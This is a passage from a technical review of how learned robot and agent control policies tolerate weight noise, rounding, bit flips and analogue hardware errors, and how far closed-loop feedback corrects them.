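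The direction of a weight error matters as well as its size. Cheng and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate new sets of weights. For the spin kick, a typical generated network differed from its nearest trained network by as much as if random noise of 0.09 had been added. The generated networks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for networks with random noise of that size. A policy can evidently tolerate large weight changes in some directions but not in others, so the average size of the errors does not fully predict the damage they will do.

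An average over many weights can also hide the effect of a single one. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varied one weight of a trained humanoid policy and plotted the policy's performance over 1,000 steps. The curve was full of peaks, dips and sudden jumps, partly because an episode ends when the humanoid falls. The paper used the plot to explain why simple gradient methods get stuck in training, but the plot also implies that a small change in one weight can decide whether the robot falls.

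Cheng and colleagues did not push the noisy networks, so these G1 results do not measure the combined effect of weight noise and pushes. For each skill, they trained one network with domain randomization and one without it, starting from the same initial weights. Adding equal noise to both networks would be a small test of whether training for varied physics also protects against internal errors. They compared only the networks' weights, which differed substantially in value but had a similar overall pattern.

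Networks trained to copy the commands of existing policies performed almost as well as the originals, with walking success of 99.8 percent compared with 99.9 percent, but their weights tended to be smaller. Blending a copy's weights with the original's produced a network that could not complete the movement. Trained walking policies can therefore behave almost identically and still have very different weights, as the theory allows, but it remains untested whether such policies differ in how well they tolerate errors.

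### Noise in a simulated rat's spinal circuit

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher tolerance, but for an unusual controller. The researchers modelled the part of a rat's spinal cord that produces walking and connected it to a simulated rat body with 38 powered joints. A central circuit generates the rhythm of the four legs. They tuned its 33 parameters by hand and then froze them. They used augmented random search to train the remaining 2,200 or so parameters, which process the sensor signals and drive the joints. This method tries random changes to the parameters and moves toward those that earn more reward.

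Each connection weight in the rhythm circuit was multiplied by a random factor that averaged 1 and could not change the weight's sign. Each of three trained models ran 30 trials at every noise level, at a speed where the intact rat trots. Trotting remained the most common gait even when the factors had a standard deviation of 0.5, which made a typical weight wrong by a third or more.

They also introduced errors in the activations by scaling down the outputs of particular types of neuron. Two types, V0v and V0d, keep the left and right legs moving alternately. The rat kept trotting until the output of these neurons fell to about 35 percent of normal. By 10 percent it had switched to bounding, with the left and right legs moving together, as mice do when they lack these neurons. Silencing another group, V3, did not affect the trot, so the location of the error mattered more than its size.

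This is good evidence that a rhythm circuit can tolerate large errors, but weak evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the disturbed weights were tuned by hand. The noise also never changed a weight's sign, which a single flipped bit can do. The researchers measured the type of gait instead of counting falls.

Bhattasali and colleagues tested the undamaged rat on bumps up to 4 centimetres high after training it only on flat ground. It did at least as well as two ordinary neural networks, one trained with PPO and the other with random search. This comparison is also incomplete, because the researchers did not add noise to the weights of the ordinary networks. They caution that the bump test measures how well the controllers transfer to one kind of terrain, not their general robustness.

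### Rounding during training

Rounding is predictable, so Kresse and Lampert could train their policies with it in place. They simulated five robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a running half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each robot, they searched for the smallest network and the fewest bits that still matched a full-precision policy with 256 units per hidden layer.

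| Robot | Units per hidden layer | Bits per weight and internal activation | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Walker | 128 | 2 | 3 |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 |

The standard for a match was fairly loose. A rounded policy matched if its average reward was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average over ten training runs. The full-precision hopper earned about 2,700 points with a standard deviation of about 700, so a rounded hopper could earn about a quarter less and still match.

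The rounding results show that walking does not require precise weights, but not that a walking policy corrects errors in its weights. Three-bit rounding produces errors with a standard deviation of about 7 percent of the layer's largest weight. If the largest weight is three times the spread of the weights, that is about 0.2 of the spread, twice the noise that made dancing G1 robots fail more than a third of the time. This comparison is misleading because a policy trained with rounding computes on its chip what it computed in training, so deployment adds no new error for feedback to reject.

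Kresse and Lampert also varied the precision of one part of the network at a time. Coarse outputs did the least harm and mattered only at 2 bits. Coarse weights and internal activations did more, and coarse inputs usually did the most. They attribute this order to the first layer being unable to distinguish similar sensor readings when it is coarse, while later layers spread the information over many units. The order also agrees with loop theory, in which feedback reduces errors at the command the most and errors at the comparison with the sensor the least. This may be a coincidence, since these networks could adapt to the rounding throughout training.

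On average across ten policies per robot, the rounded policies tolerated sensor noise of up to half the normal variation in each input. Kresse and Lampert suggest that this is because coarse inputs absorb small amounts of noise, and because training with rounding forces a policy to issue similar commands for neighbouring input values.

However, most of the rounded policies were also much smaller than the full-precision ones, so the test can't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of size. It is also less useful for judging existing robots than the reverse test would be. It suggests that training with an internal imperfection may help a policy tolerate an environmental disturbance, whereas the usual hope is that training against pushes and sensor noise will also protect against internal errors.

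### Rounding after training

Rounding a trained policy's weights is a disturbance because the rounded weights differ from those optimized in training. *Go1 locomotion policies at nine precisions*, a set of results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tests this on a simulated Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. It covers a single policy trained once with PPO on flat ground, so it is weaker evidence than the larger studies. But it also tests each rounded version against environmental disturbances, with 500 episodes per condition.

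The two right-hand columns show the friction and sensor noise levels at which half the episodes fail, with friction given as a fraction of its normal value. A policy is better if it reaches this point at lower friction or higher noise.

| Weights | Change in reward | Friction limit | Sensor-noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | (baseline) | 0.189 | 0.142 |
| 8-bit, one scale per channel | None measurable | 0.205 | 0.142 |
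| 4-bit, one scale per 32 weights | −0.7% | 0.207 | 0.140 |
| 4-bit, one scale per channel | −2.3% | 0.241 | 0.127 |

With weights rounded to 4 bits and one scale per channel, the robot lost only 2.3 percent of its reward on normal ground, but it needed about 28 percent more friction to stay up half the time and tolerated about 11 percent less sensor noise. The confidence intervals for both limits, given on the project's demonstration page, *How few bits does a closed-loop robot controller need*, do not overlap with those of the 32-bit policy. Giving each group of 32 weights its own scale avoided most of the loss, because a large weight then makes the rounding coarser for fewer other weights.

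As with the frozen roll rate in ANYmal, an internal error that hardly affects ordinary walking made the robot less able to withstand outside disturbances. A test in easy conditions can therefore overestimate how well feedback handles internal errors, because feedback may be correcting them only when nothing else goes wrong.

At the extreme, the Go1 lost 91 percent of its reward when each weight could take only three values. Kresse and Lampert's walker, ant and hopper worked with only four values per weight. This suggests that training with the rounding in place can help considerably, though the robots and training algorithms also differ.

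The most damaging errors came from rounding the numbers the policy uses to normalize its inputs. Before the first layer, the policy subtracts a stored average from each input and divides the result by a stored scale. These averages and scales make up 0.05 percent of the parameters. Rounding them to 8 bits along with the weights made every 8-bit version measurably worse. At 4 bits, some scales became zero, and dividing by them produced commands that were no longer finite numbers, which feedback cannot correct.

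Like the integrator's sum in an engine controller, these stored scales occupy little memory, but an error in them does disproportionate harm. A second copy would protect them and, unlike a copy of the whole network, would take little memory.

The Go1 project's hypothesis was that errors in single commands would poorly predict a rounded policy's closed-loop performance, but its results did not support this. The mismatch between the two that was found in imitation policies with offset position readings apparently isn't universal.

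### Worst-case searches outside the network

Researchers have searched much more thoroughly for environmental disturbances that make a walking robot fall than for internal hardware disturbances that do. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained an adversarial neural network to topple the robot ANYmal. At every time step, the adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance within set limits. It loses a point for every time step the robot stays up and gains points for tilting it, shaking it or driving its motors beyond their torque limits.

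The first target was a simple policy for walking without seeing the terrain. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Four standard tests with forces in the same range, including constant pushes, changing pushes and sudden impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had five minutes to topple the robot with joysticks, only three succeeded.

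The second target was a far more capable policy, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the operator's velocity command by up to 0.5 metres per second, shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons. No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, the researchers used only the first two types. As in simulation, orientation errors of up to 3 degrees destabilized the robot, but errors of up to 2 degrees did not.

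Shi and colleagues then continued training this policy, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5 percent of cases. The improved policy withstood newly trained adversaries, even when they could shift the orientation estimate by 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. This remedy has limits. After the simple policy was trained further against pushes from only one side, a new adversary defeated it by pushing from the other.

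These experiments tested only environmental disturbances. The adversaries changed the policies' inputs and pushed on the robot, but the networks always computed correctly. Shi and colleagues also set aside earlier work on attacks against joint torques, partly because extreme torque failures are uncommon in real use. But an error inside a policy reaches the robot as wrong joint commands, which their search did not cover. If training against pushes from the left does not protect a robot against pushes from the right, there is little reason to assume that it protects against a corrupted weight.

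A worst-case search can exaggerate how often random bit flips from cosmic rays would cause failures. It is still relevant because a corrupted weight has a persistent effect that varies with the robot's posture, which makes it more like an adversarial disturbance than random noise. Random tests can also miss severe internal weaknesses, as the seven memory values in the other ANYmal policy show.

The same method could test internal faults by having an adversary choose which weight or activation to corrupt, within limits set by the hardware, such as one flipped bit per episode. Shi and colleagues used their adversaries to rank three policies by the smallest pushes that made them fall. The policy trained without random pushes did worst, the one trained with them did better, and the one trained further against an adversary did best. Repeating the test with internal faults would show whether the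 three policies rank the same way when the errors are in their own computation.

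## Bit-error experiments on navigation, embodied agents and robot arms

Most studies that inject bit errors into learned closed-loop policies use navigation, computer games or robot arms rather than walking. They are still relevant to walking robots because they measure how well a neural policy tolerates its own computing errors. But none of these studies tested a classical controller on the same task with the same errors, and the two most recent used policies trained at least partly by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

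### Navigation with corrupted memory

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, started with an agent that crossed a grid one cell at a time. It earned a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering a trap. The agent learned by Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. One version of the agent kept its estimates in a table, with an entry for every action in every cell, and the other computed them with a neural network.

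After training, the researchers flipped bits in the stored numbers. Some flips affected only a single read of a number, so they could change just one decision, while others stayed in memory for the whole journey. The temporary flips had a negligible effect on how often the agent reached the goal compared with the lasting ones.

For example, an agent that wrongly steps left once can choose again from its new cell, so it loses only a couple of steps unless it has landed in a trap. But if a corrupted table entry always sends the agent left from cell A to cell B, and B's correct entry sends it right, back to A, the agent will go back and forth forever. Observing its position correctly at every step doesn't help, because its response to being in A is wrong.

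Wan and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that steers by its front camera and tries to fly as far as possible without a collision. Errors in the camera image did little harm, since the next frame replaces them and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. One-off errors in the activations did more harm, and errors in the weights did even more, partly because this kind of network reuses each weight all over the image. When activation bits were stuck at one value for the whole flight, the drone could no longer do its task.

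The drone's last layer, which sets the action directly, was the most vulnerable. Kresse and Lampert found the opposite order for rounding, where coarsely rounding the outputs did the least harm. Both results can fit loop theory, which says the harm depends on how much the rest of the network amplifies an error before it reaches the command. The drone's early layers end in ReLU functions and pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), and these discard many wrong values.

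The researchers also tested the drone's network in three 16-bit number formats. The drone flew equally well with all of them when there were no errors, but with bit flips, the format with the narrowest range did best. In that format, flipping the highest bit below the sign changes a number by 8, compared with 512 in the format with the widest range.

### Faults during training, and two remedies

Faults during training are less harmful because the agent can adapt to them. In the grid experiments, a few flips in an early episode barely changed the final policy. The neural version recovered from flips in about half as many episodes as the tabular one. The agent could even adapt to permanently stuck bits, for example by learning a route around a cell with a corrupted entry.

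The neural version could adapt to having up to 0.7 percent of its bits stuck at 0, but training failed with only 0.2 percent stuck at 1. Its weights were mostly small and had seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a bit stuck at 1 was more likely to change a weight and could make it very large. *BERRY* (2023) later deliberately trained drone policies with bit errors so that the drones' processors could run at lower voltage.

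Wan and colleagues tested a remedy for each stage. During training, the program treated a 25 percent drop in reward within 50 episodes as a sign of a fault and made the agent explore more. With this change, almost all flips in the first 800 of about 1,000 episodes were harmless. During use, the program skipped any weight outside the normal range for its layer plus a 10 percent margin. This doubled the agent's success rate on the grid and increased the drone's flight distance by 39 percent, while adding less than 3 percent to the running time. Like the range check in the engine controller, this check misses wrong values within the range.

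### A drone with conventional software

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested the nearest classical counterpart, a simulated drone that maps obstacles, plans a path to a destination with a search algorithm and follows the path with a PID controller. They flipped one bit in one part of the software per flight and flew 100 missions for each part. The flips cut the success rate by up to 8 percent and lengthened flights by up to 57 percent.

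Bit flips in planning and control were more dangerous than flips in the obstacle map, which did almost no harm because neighbouring cells still marked the obstacle. *VAP* (2024) reports the same pattern for conventional software in self-driving vehicles. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested a driving system built from separate modules by injecting 2,400 faults into the graphics processor. Only 1.9 percent changed the commands to the vehicle, and none caused a safety violation.

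Conventional systems therefore often survive one-off errors too. But these results can't show whether learned policies tolerate errors better or worse than classical ones, because Hsiao and colleagues left out memory faults, which did the most harm to the learned grid policies, and their drone had a different task from the drone with a learned policy.

### Noise in resistive memory

Resistive memory stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance. Like other analogue processors, the chip computes by summing currents. A converter then turns each sum into a digital number by comparing it with a set of reference voltages. If the reference voltages don't suit that converter, it tends to repeat the same mistakes.

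In *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured such errors on a test chip and added them to simulations of two policies trained by reinforcement learning. One part of the error was fixed for each memory cell, and the rest varied between readings. The researchers tuned the reference voltages either once for each module of eight converters or separately for every converter.

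| Condition | Grid: missions won | Drone: average distance before a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded numbers, no noise | About 95% | 899 m |
| Noise, one tuning per module | 78.2% | Under 20 m |
| Noise, one tuning per converter | Not reported | 691 m |

The study reports no noisy runs without tuning, so it shows how much finer tuning improves on coarser tuning, but not how much tuning helps compared with none. With one tuning per module, the drone crashed more than 40 times as often per metre as it did without noise, but with one tuning per converter it crashed only about 30 percent more often.

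Feedback evidently could not compensate for the coarser tuning, probably because converters in the same module differ, so a shared setting leaves some of them with a lasting error. The drone gets a new camera image at every step but processes every image with the same faulty converters.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tasks with a sequence of decisions are more sensitive to noise than tasks such as image classification. Their evidence is mixed. With one tuning per converter, a large image classifier's accuracy fell only from 83 to 82 percent, while the drone's flight distance fell by 23 percent. But with one tuning per module, the image classifier failed too. Accuracy and flight distance are also hard to compare. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) warns that bit-flip tests on vision networks apply to control only once engineers have traced the errors through to the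 robot's actions.

Reading resistive memory can also change its resistance. After deliberately harsh use, these changes reduced a smaller image classifier's accuracy from 87 to 66 percent. At the low voltage that Wei and colleagues recommend, the resistance hardly changed in 250 seconds of reading. A robot's policy reads its weights at every control step, so at higher voltages the fault could grow while the robot is working.

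### A planner and a controller in Minecraft

In the CREATE study, Xie and colleagues compared two networks in JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. One network makes decisions rarely and the other makes them constantly. The *planner*, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, breaks a task such as obtaining a stone pickaxe into subtasks. The *controller*, a network with 61 million parameters, uses the screen image to choose an action at each step. A subtask can take hundreds of steps, and the planner runs again only if a subtask is still unfinished after 600.

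Xie and colleagues describe the controller as a reinforcement learning model, but Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, who built it, fine-tuned it to imitate recorded gameplay (*STEVE-1*, 2023). Xie and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than their description suggests.

The researchers wanted to know how far they could lower the processor's voltage before timing violations ruined the agent's play. They simulated the violations by flipping random bits in the results of matrix multiplications, first in the planner and then in the controller, with at least 100 trials per condition. They assumed that error-correcting memory kept the weights intact, so every error was transient, though new ones kept occurring.

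The planner's success rate collapsed near a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The controller's fell sharply only near 10⁻⁴, a rate 5,000 times higher. (The paper's introduction puts the planner's limit nearer 10⁻⁷, which still leaves a thousandfold gap.)

Xie and colleagues attribute much of this gap to feedback. A wrong action lasts only one step before the controller chooses again using a new image, and often several actions would do equally well. A wrong plan can send the agent after the wrong thing for hundreds of steps. Even if the computational error behind it is transient, its effect persists until the planner runs again, much as a one-off error in an integrator's sum persists until the loop corrects it.

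The controller's tolerance also depended on what it was doing. Feedback works best when there is time to correct a mistake and more than one way to succeed. The controller's success at mining logs and stone fell abruptly at bit-error rates above 10⁻⁴, while its success at obtaining chicken and wool declined gradually. In mining logs, errors injected during the search for a tree mostly caused small detours, but errors during the chopping, which requires a precise sequence of strikes, could make the whole subtask fail.

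But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the planner and controller also differ in size, training and internal structure. The researchers did not vary how often the planner ran or make the controller act without new images. They did find a large difference inside the networks.

### How normalization spreads an error

Both networks use *normalization*, which rescales a group of activations according to their overall size. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations with a typical size of 1, and a fault changes one of them to 100. The root mean square, a common measure of typical size, rises from 1 to about 3.3. The network divides every activation by it, so the other 999 shrink to less than a third of their correct values.

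In the planner, errors in components followed by normalization did far more harm than errors elsewhere, while in the controller the location made little difference. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of large language models to produce a few activations far larger than the rest. In one of their examples, an error raised the average of a group of activations in the planner from 5.4 to 9.9. In a similar example from the controller, the standard deviation rose only from 7.05 to 7.21.

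*ReaLM* (2025), which shares several researchers with CREATE, found the same weakness in two other language models. Their components before normalization could tolerate many small errors but not a few large ones. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that faults in the normalization step itself were the least harmful of the four kinds it tested. This is compatible with *ReaLM*'s finding, because a large error that arrives before normalization distorts all the values being normalized together, while an error during the step may affect only part of the result.

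Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by *rotating* the planner's activations, which means mixing them so that no single one is very large. For example, a rotation can turn the pair of activations (10, 0) into about (7.1, 7.1), which has the same overall size. The next layer's weights undo the mixing, so the rotated planner computes the same outputs as the original in exact arithmetic, but it tolerates more errors. Two networks can therefore behave identically on perfect hardware but differ in internal sensitivity.

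They also added a circuit that replaces any result outside the valid range with zero. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, this alone raised the planner's success rate at obtaining a wooden pickaxe from 0 to 85 percent. With both protections, the planner succeeded at the stone-pickaxe task 85.6 percent of the time even at an error rate of 10⁻², compared with 90.4 percent at 10⁻⁶. The protections gave the planner no extra feedback, so much of its original weakness must have come from the network itself, and the 5,000-fold gap is poor evidence of how much feedback helps.

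### What the protections saved

A third protection adjusts the controller's voltage during play. When the agent is searching for a tree, the controller rates many actions about equally, and a mistake does little harm. When it is chopping, the controller rates one action well above the rest, and a mistake is serious. A small separate network predicts from the screen and the subtask how evenly the controller will rate its actions. Every five steps, a circuit lowers the voltage if the predicted ratings are even and raises it if they are uneven. The lower voltage thus allows more computing errors when feedback can easily correct them.

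| Protection | Where it applies | Computing energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing out-of-range results with zero | Both networks | 11.1% |
| Rotating the activations | Planner | 18.8% |
| Adjusting the voltage during play | Controller | 10.7% |
| All three | | 40.6% |

These are averages over eight Minecraft tasks, with no loss of success. At 0.75 volts instead of the usual 0.9, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded, while the first two protections together restored 97 percent of its error-free success rate. Including memory access, the savings are 29.5 to 37.3 percent of the chip's energy, depending on the network. Xie and colleagues estimate that this would extend a robot's battery life by 15 to 30 percent. All these figures come from circuit simulations, not a finished chip.

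Safely adjusting the voltage may be harder in a walking robot, because its ability to recover can change sharply within a single stride, as ANYmal's did. A similar system would have to predict when the robot is vulnerable, and it might not be able to do that from how evenly the policy rates its actions.

### Random and targeted errors in robot-arm policies

CREATE assumed that the stored weights stay correct. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tested weights that stay wrong for the whole task. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models in this study learned mainly by imitating demonstrations.

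Gao and colleagues stored the models' weights as 8-bit integers and compared random bit flips with flips chosen to do as much damage as possible, which represent an attack or very bad luck. The models generate movements differently. One version of OpenVLA selects each part of a movement from 256 options, as a language model selects words, while π₀ and π₀.₅ start with random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps.

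| Model and setting | Success with correct weights | With random flips | With targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
| π₀, simulation | 70% | About the same (300 flips) | 0% (about 100 flips) |
| π₀.₅, simulation | 93% | 97% (300 flips) | 0% (300 flips) |
| π₀.₅, real arm | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 (100 flips) | 0 of 20 (100 flips) |

The small differences between results with correct weights and with random bit flips are probably due to chance. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reran robot policies with unchanged weights and matching random seeds, and between 28 and 58 percent of the paired episodes ended differently. Random flips may still do a small amount of harm that tests with 20 to 50 trials would miss.

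OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights, or 56 billion bits, so 300 flips amount to a bit error rate of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹. In a walking policy with 40,000 weights stored the same way, 300 flips would corrupt about one bit in every thousand. The result shows that very large networks can survive a few hundred random flips, but it provides little evidence about how a small policy would perform on low-voltage memory.

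The number format also helps explain the tolerance. When Gao and colleagues instead stored the weights of another OpenVLA version in a floating-point format, ten or more random bit flips produced outputs that were not valid numbers.

### Sensitive layers and repeated mistakes

The most damaging flips were concentrated in a few layers. In OpenVLA, they were in an early layer of the language model. In a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements directly, they were also in the final layers that produce the action. In π₀, they were mostly in the last layer of the part that generates movements. Random tests can easily miss these layers, as with the seven memory values in ANYmal's policy.

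Protecting only these places helped some models. When the researchers shielded OpenVLA's sensitive early layer, which contains 3.1 percent of the weights, and chose new bits to flip among the rest, the success rate was still 80 percent after three flips and 60 percent after 100. When they instead shielded the same number of randomly chosen weights, the success rate was 10 percent after three flips. But shielding 14 percent of the weights in the movement-generating part of π₀ did not prevent failure. Gao and colleagues suspect that π₀ needs more flips to fail because its repeated refinement of each movement dampens errors, but their tests did not confirm this.

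The three flips that made OpenVLA fail completely changed each command by 0.105 on average. A typical command from this model has a size of only 0.169, so the errors were large from the start, at more than half the size of the command. Gao and colleagues call the change modest and attribute the failure to errors that build up over about 200 steps, which may well have happened too.

Either way, feedback repeatedly failed to correct the arm's position. Each new image showed the displacement, but the same damaged network computed every correction. In a separate test on recorded images, 30 bit flips reversed the direction of 41 percent of OpenVLA's commands. A reversed correction pushes the arm further from the correct position, much as the flipped sign bit made the two-stage control loop unstable.

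Many of these models also get less feedback than a walking policy does, because they compute several movements at a time (eight in one OpenVLA version). If the arm carries out the whole batch before the model receives a new image, even a transient error can affect several movements. This may be one reason *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* cites disturbed actions as particularly harmful to such models, although the pole-balancing policies of Glossop and colleagues tolerated disturbed actions better than other disturbances.

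On the real arm, the task was to place a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded 16 times with random flips and never with targeted flips. This difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Almost all the targeted flips were in the layer that outputs the movement, and 96 of the 100 changed a weight's sign, while the random flips were spread over the whole network and all eight bit positions. Testing random sign flips in that layer alone would show how much of the damage came from the location and type of error, which could also occur by accident, and how much came from deliberately choosing individual weights.

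## Learned controllers on physical hardware

Running a policy on a real analogue device exposes it to the device's own errors, whereas injected faults are only as realistic as the assumptions behind them. Three recent studies ran part of a reinforcement learning policy on such a device, but the machine it controlled was simulated in all three.

Two of the devices compute with light. *Hardware-Software Collaborative Computing of Photonic Spiking Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Continuous Control* (Yu, Xiang et al., 2025) uses a photonic chip in a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. *Hardware implementation of photonic neuromorphic autonomous navigation* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2026) uses lasers in a policy that steers a wheeled robot around obstacles. The third is a mixed-signal chip, which combines analogue neurons with digital circuits. *Training slow silicon neurons to control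 extremely fast robots* (Ambrosini, Blakowski et al., 2026) uses one to teach a robot arm to play air hockey.

| | Running robot | Navigation | Air hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part on the device | Second of three weight layers | Last layer of 128 spiking neurons | 1,020 neurons with fixed random connections |
| Hardware error | Weights: 0.81 similarity to target. Outputs: off by less than 2.2% | 3 of 5,888 activations wrong on one trip, 7 of 11,904 on another | Not reported |
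| Error present in training | Weight error, in a final round of training | No, only the device's design limits | Yes, throughout |
| Comparison with a digital run | Reward of 5,831, compared with about 6,000 | Activations only, no driving score | No matched digital run |
| Simulated physics | MuJoCo | Gazebo | MuJoCo |

### A photonic layer in a running robot

The photonic chip multiplies 16 inputs by a 16-by-16 matrix of weights. It splits and recombines beams of light, and 152 tiny heaters control how the beams interfere and so how much light reaches each output. The chip held 256 of the policy's 624 weights, and electronics computed the other layers and all the nonlinear functions.

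Yu and colleagues first trained the policy in software. They then adjusted the heater voltages by making small random changes and following those that brought the chip's weights closer to the trained ones. The match levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical apart from overall size and 0 means unrelated. This is a poor match, because even with the best possible rescaling, the remaining error is 59 percent as large as the weights.

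Yet the chip's outputs differed from the software's by less than 2.2 percent. The two figures probably differ because they have different baselines. After calibrating the chip, the researchers trained the policy further using the chip's actual weights, and they probably compared the chip's outputs with those of this retrained version. If so, retraining compensated for the large, fixed error, and the 2.2 percent measures how faithfully the chip reproduces its actual weights.

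The reward after retraining was 5,831 ± 495, so the drop from the original 6,000 is well within normal variation. The chip's small size seems to reduce the reward more than its errors do. For comparison, the study lists policies with 192 to 400 units per layer that earned roughly 9,600 to 11,000 on versions of the same task.

The study describes its system as closed-loop, but its accuracy test fed the chip 1,000 recorded states. A wrong output could not change the next input, so errors could not build up or be corrected by feedback. A cooler held the chip at 25 °C because temperature changes disturb the interference. A chip inside a working robot would need similar temperature control or have to tolerate the drift.

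An earlier experiment with a photonic layer of the same size suggests how errors in a layer affect the controller's commands. *Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test on 200 recorded states from a pendulum task, in which 0.125 percent of the layer's results were wrong but 2 percent of the final commands were. If the layer produced 16 results per state, four of its 3,200 results and four of the 200 commands were wrong, which would be consistent with each wrong result causing one wrong command.

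In November 2026 the group moved on to a simulated arm that reaches for a target. *Opto-Electronic Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Based on MZI for Robotic Manipulator Control* (Yu, Xiang et al., 2026) describes adding noise during training to the arm's joint readings, its estimate of the target's position and its motor outputs, while the chip again computed the second layer. Running policies trained with and without that noise on the same chip would directly test whether training for environmental disturbances also helps with a device's own errors.

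### Lasers that misfire

In the navigation policy, each laser acts as a neuron by emitting a pulse when its input is strong enough. To suit photonic hardware, Chen and colleagues trained the network with only positive weights in its hidden layers and no constant offsets, but they did not simulate misfires. They then replayed the inputs from two simulated trips, one of 46 commands and one of 93.

The error rates were 0.051 percent on the first trip (3 errors) and 0.059 percent on the second (7 errors). Because each command depends on 128 activations, these errors could have affected up to 7 percent of commands on the first trip and 8 percent on the second. The study compares the pulses but not the resulting speeds and turns, so it's unclear how much those commands changed. Its 80 percent success rate at reaching the goal is for the software policy.

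Some lasers fired when they shouldn't have and others failed to fire. In a simulation of the lasers with the same inputs, every pulse was correct, so the errors probably came from noise in the real equipment. Such errors would fall in different places on the next trip. Transient errors are the kind feedback handles best, so a closed-loop run with the lasers might well have succeeded.

### The chip that learned air hockey

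The air hockey chip was part of the control loop during learning. Fifty times a second, a computer converted the positions of the puck and the arm into pulses and sent them to the chip, whose analogue neurons responded for 20 milliseconds. The computer then multiplied the neurons' activity by learned weights to choose one of two prepared movements, either forward or toward a home position. The movement changed the simulated arm's position, which changed the next input.

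No two analogue neurons behave alike, but learning can compensate for their differences. Ambrosini and colleagues left the connections on the chip fixed and trained only the weights on the computer, using the chip's actual activity. If one neuron fires too readily, training can give it a smaller weight. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes a similar effect on an earlier chip that learned a simple version of the video game Pong. Learning matched the weights to each neuron's excitability, and the neurons' random variation served as exploration.

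Across ten training runs, each with different random connections, the success rate stabilized above 96 percent when the puck's speed varied from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. It rose above 98 percent when the starting position also varied. Widening the speed range to 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second reduced the success rate to 86 percent, which the researchers attribute to the network's limited size.

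These results show that a policy can learn to use imprecise neurons. They are weaker evidence that feedback rejects the neurons' errors, because the success rate could have stayed high for other reasons. A small error has no effect unless it changes which of the two movements the computer chooses. The weights also kept adapting during the 2,000 episodes, so they could have adjusted to slow changes in the chip. Freezing the weights and moving them to a second chip of the same design would remove this adaptation. The study's only comparison is with an earlier simulated controller that had 10,000 neurons, and the two differ in more than their hardware.

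*Adaptive motor control and learning in a spiking neural network* (2018) describes a physical miniature vehicle whose speed controller ran on a mixed-signal chip with 256 neurons. But the network implemented a classical proportional-integral controller and involved no reinforcement learning.

### Walking without joint feedback

*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* tests a policy on a physical walking robot, which the chip studies do not. The robot's errors come from sensing and delay, while the policy's network computes correctly. The robot is a Mini Pupper 2, which costs about $300. Its motors respond 76 milliseconds after a command and report only their position, so the software has to calculate joint velocity from successive positions.

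That calculation magnifies the noise in the position readings, which have a standard deviation of 0.101 radians. If the errors in successive readings are independent, subtracting one reading from the next and multiplying by 25 readings per second gives a velocity error of about √2 × 0.101 × 25 = 3.6 radians per second, close to the measured 3.17.

To test whether such readings were still useful, they added random noise to all 36 joint inputs (positions, velocities and efforts) and compared the resulting gait with the gait under clean readings. They also tried setting all 36 inputs to zero, which gave a correlation with the normal gait of 0.83 for a recurrent LSTM policy and 0.70 for a feedforward one. Noisy readings gave higher correlations than zeros up to a noise level of about 0.2, and lower ones beyond it.

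The robot's position noise is below that level, but its velocity noise is far above it, so the researchers decided not to rely on the joint sensors. The test added the same amount of noise to every joint input at once, so it doesn't establish a separate limit for velocity.

On the real robot, only 6 of the LSTM policy's 60 inputs came from sensors: three for the body's rotation rate and three for the direction of gravity. The policy used a small network's predictions of how the motors would respond to its commands instead of joint readings. The robot still walked forward, backward and sideways and turned on command.

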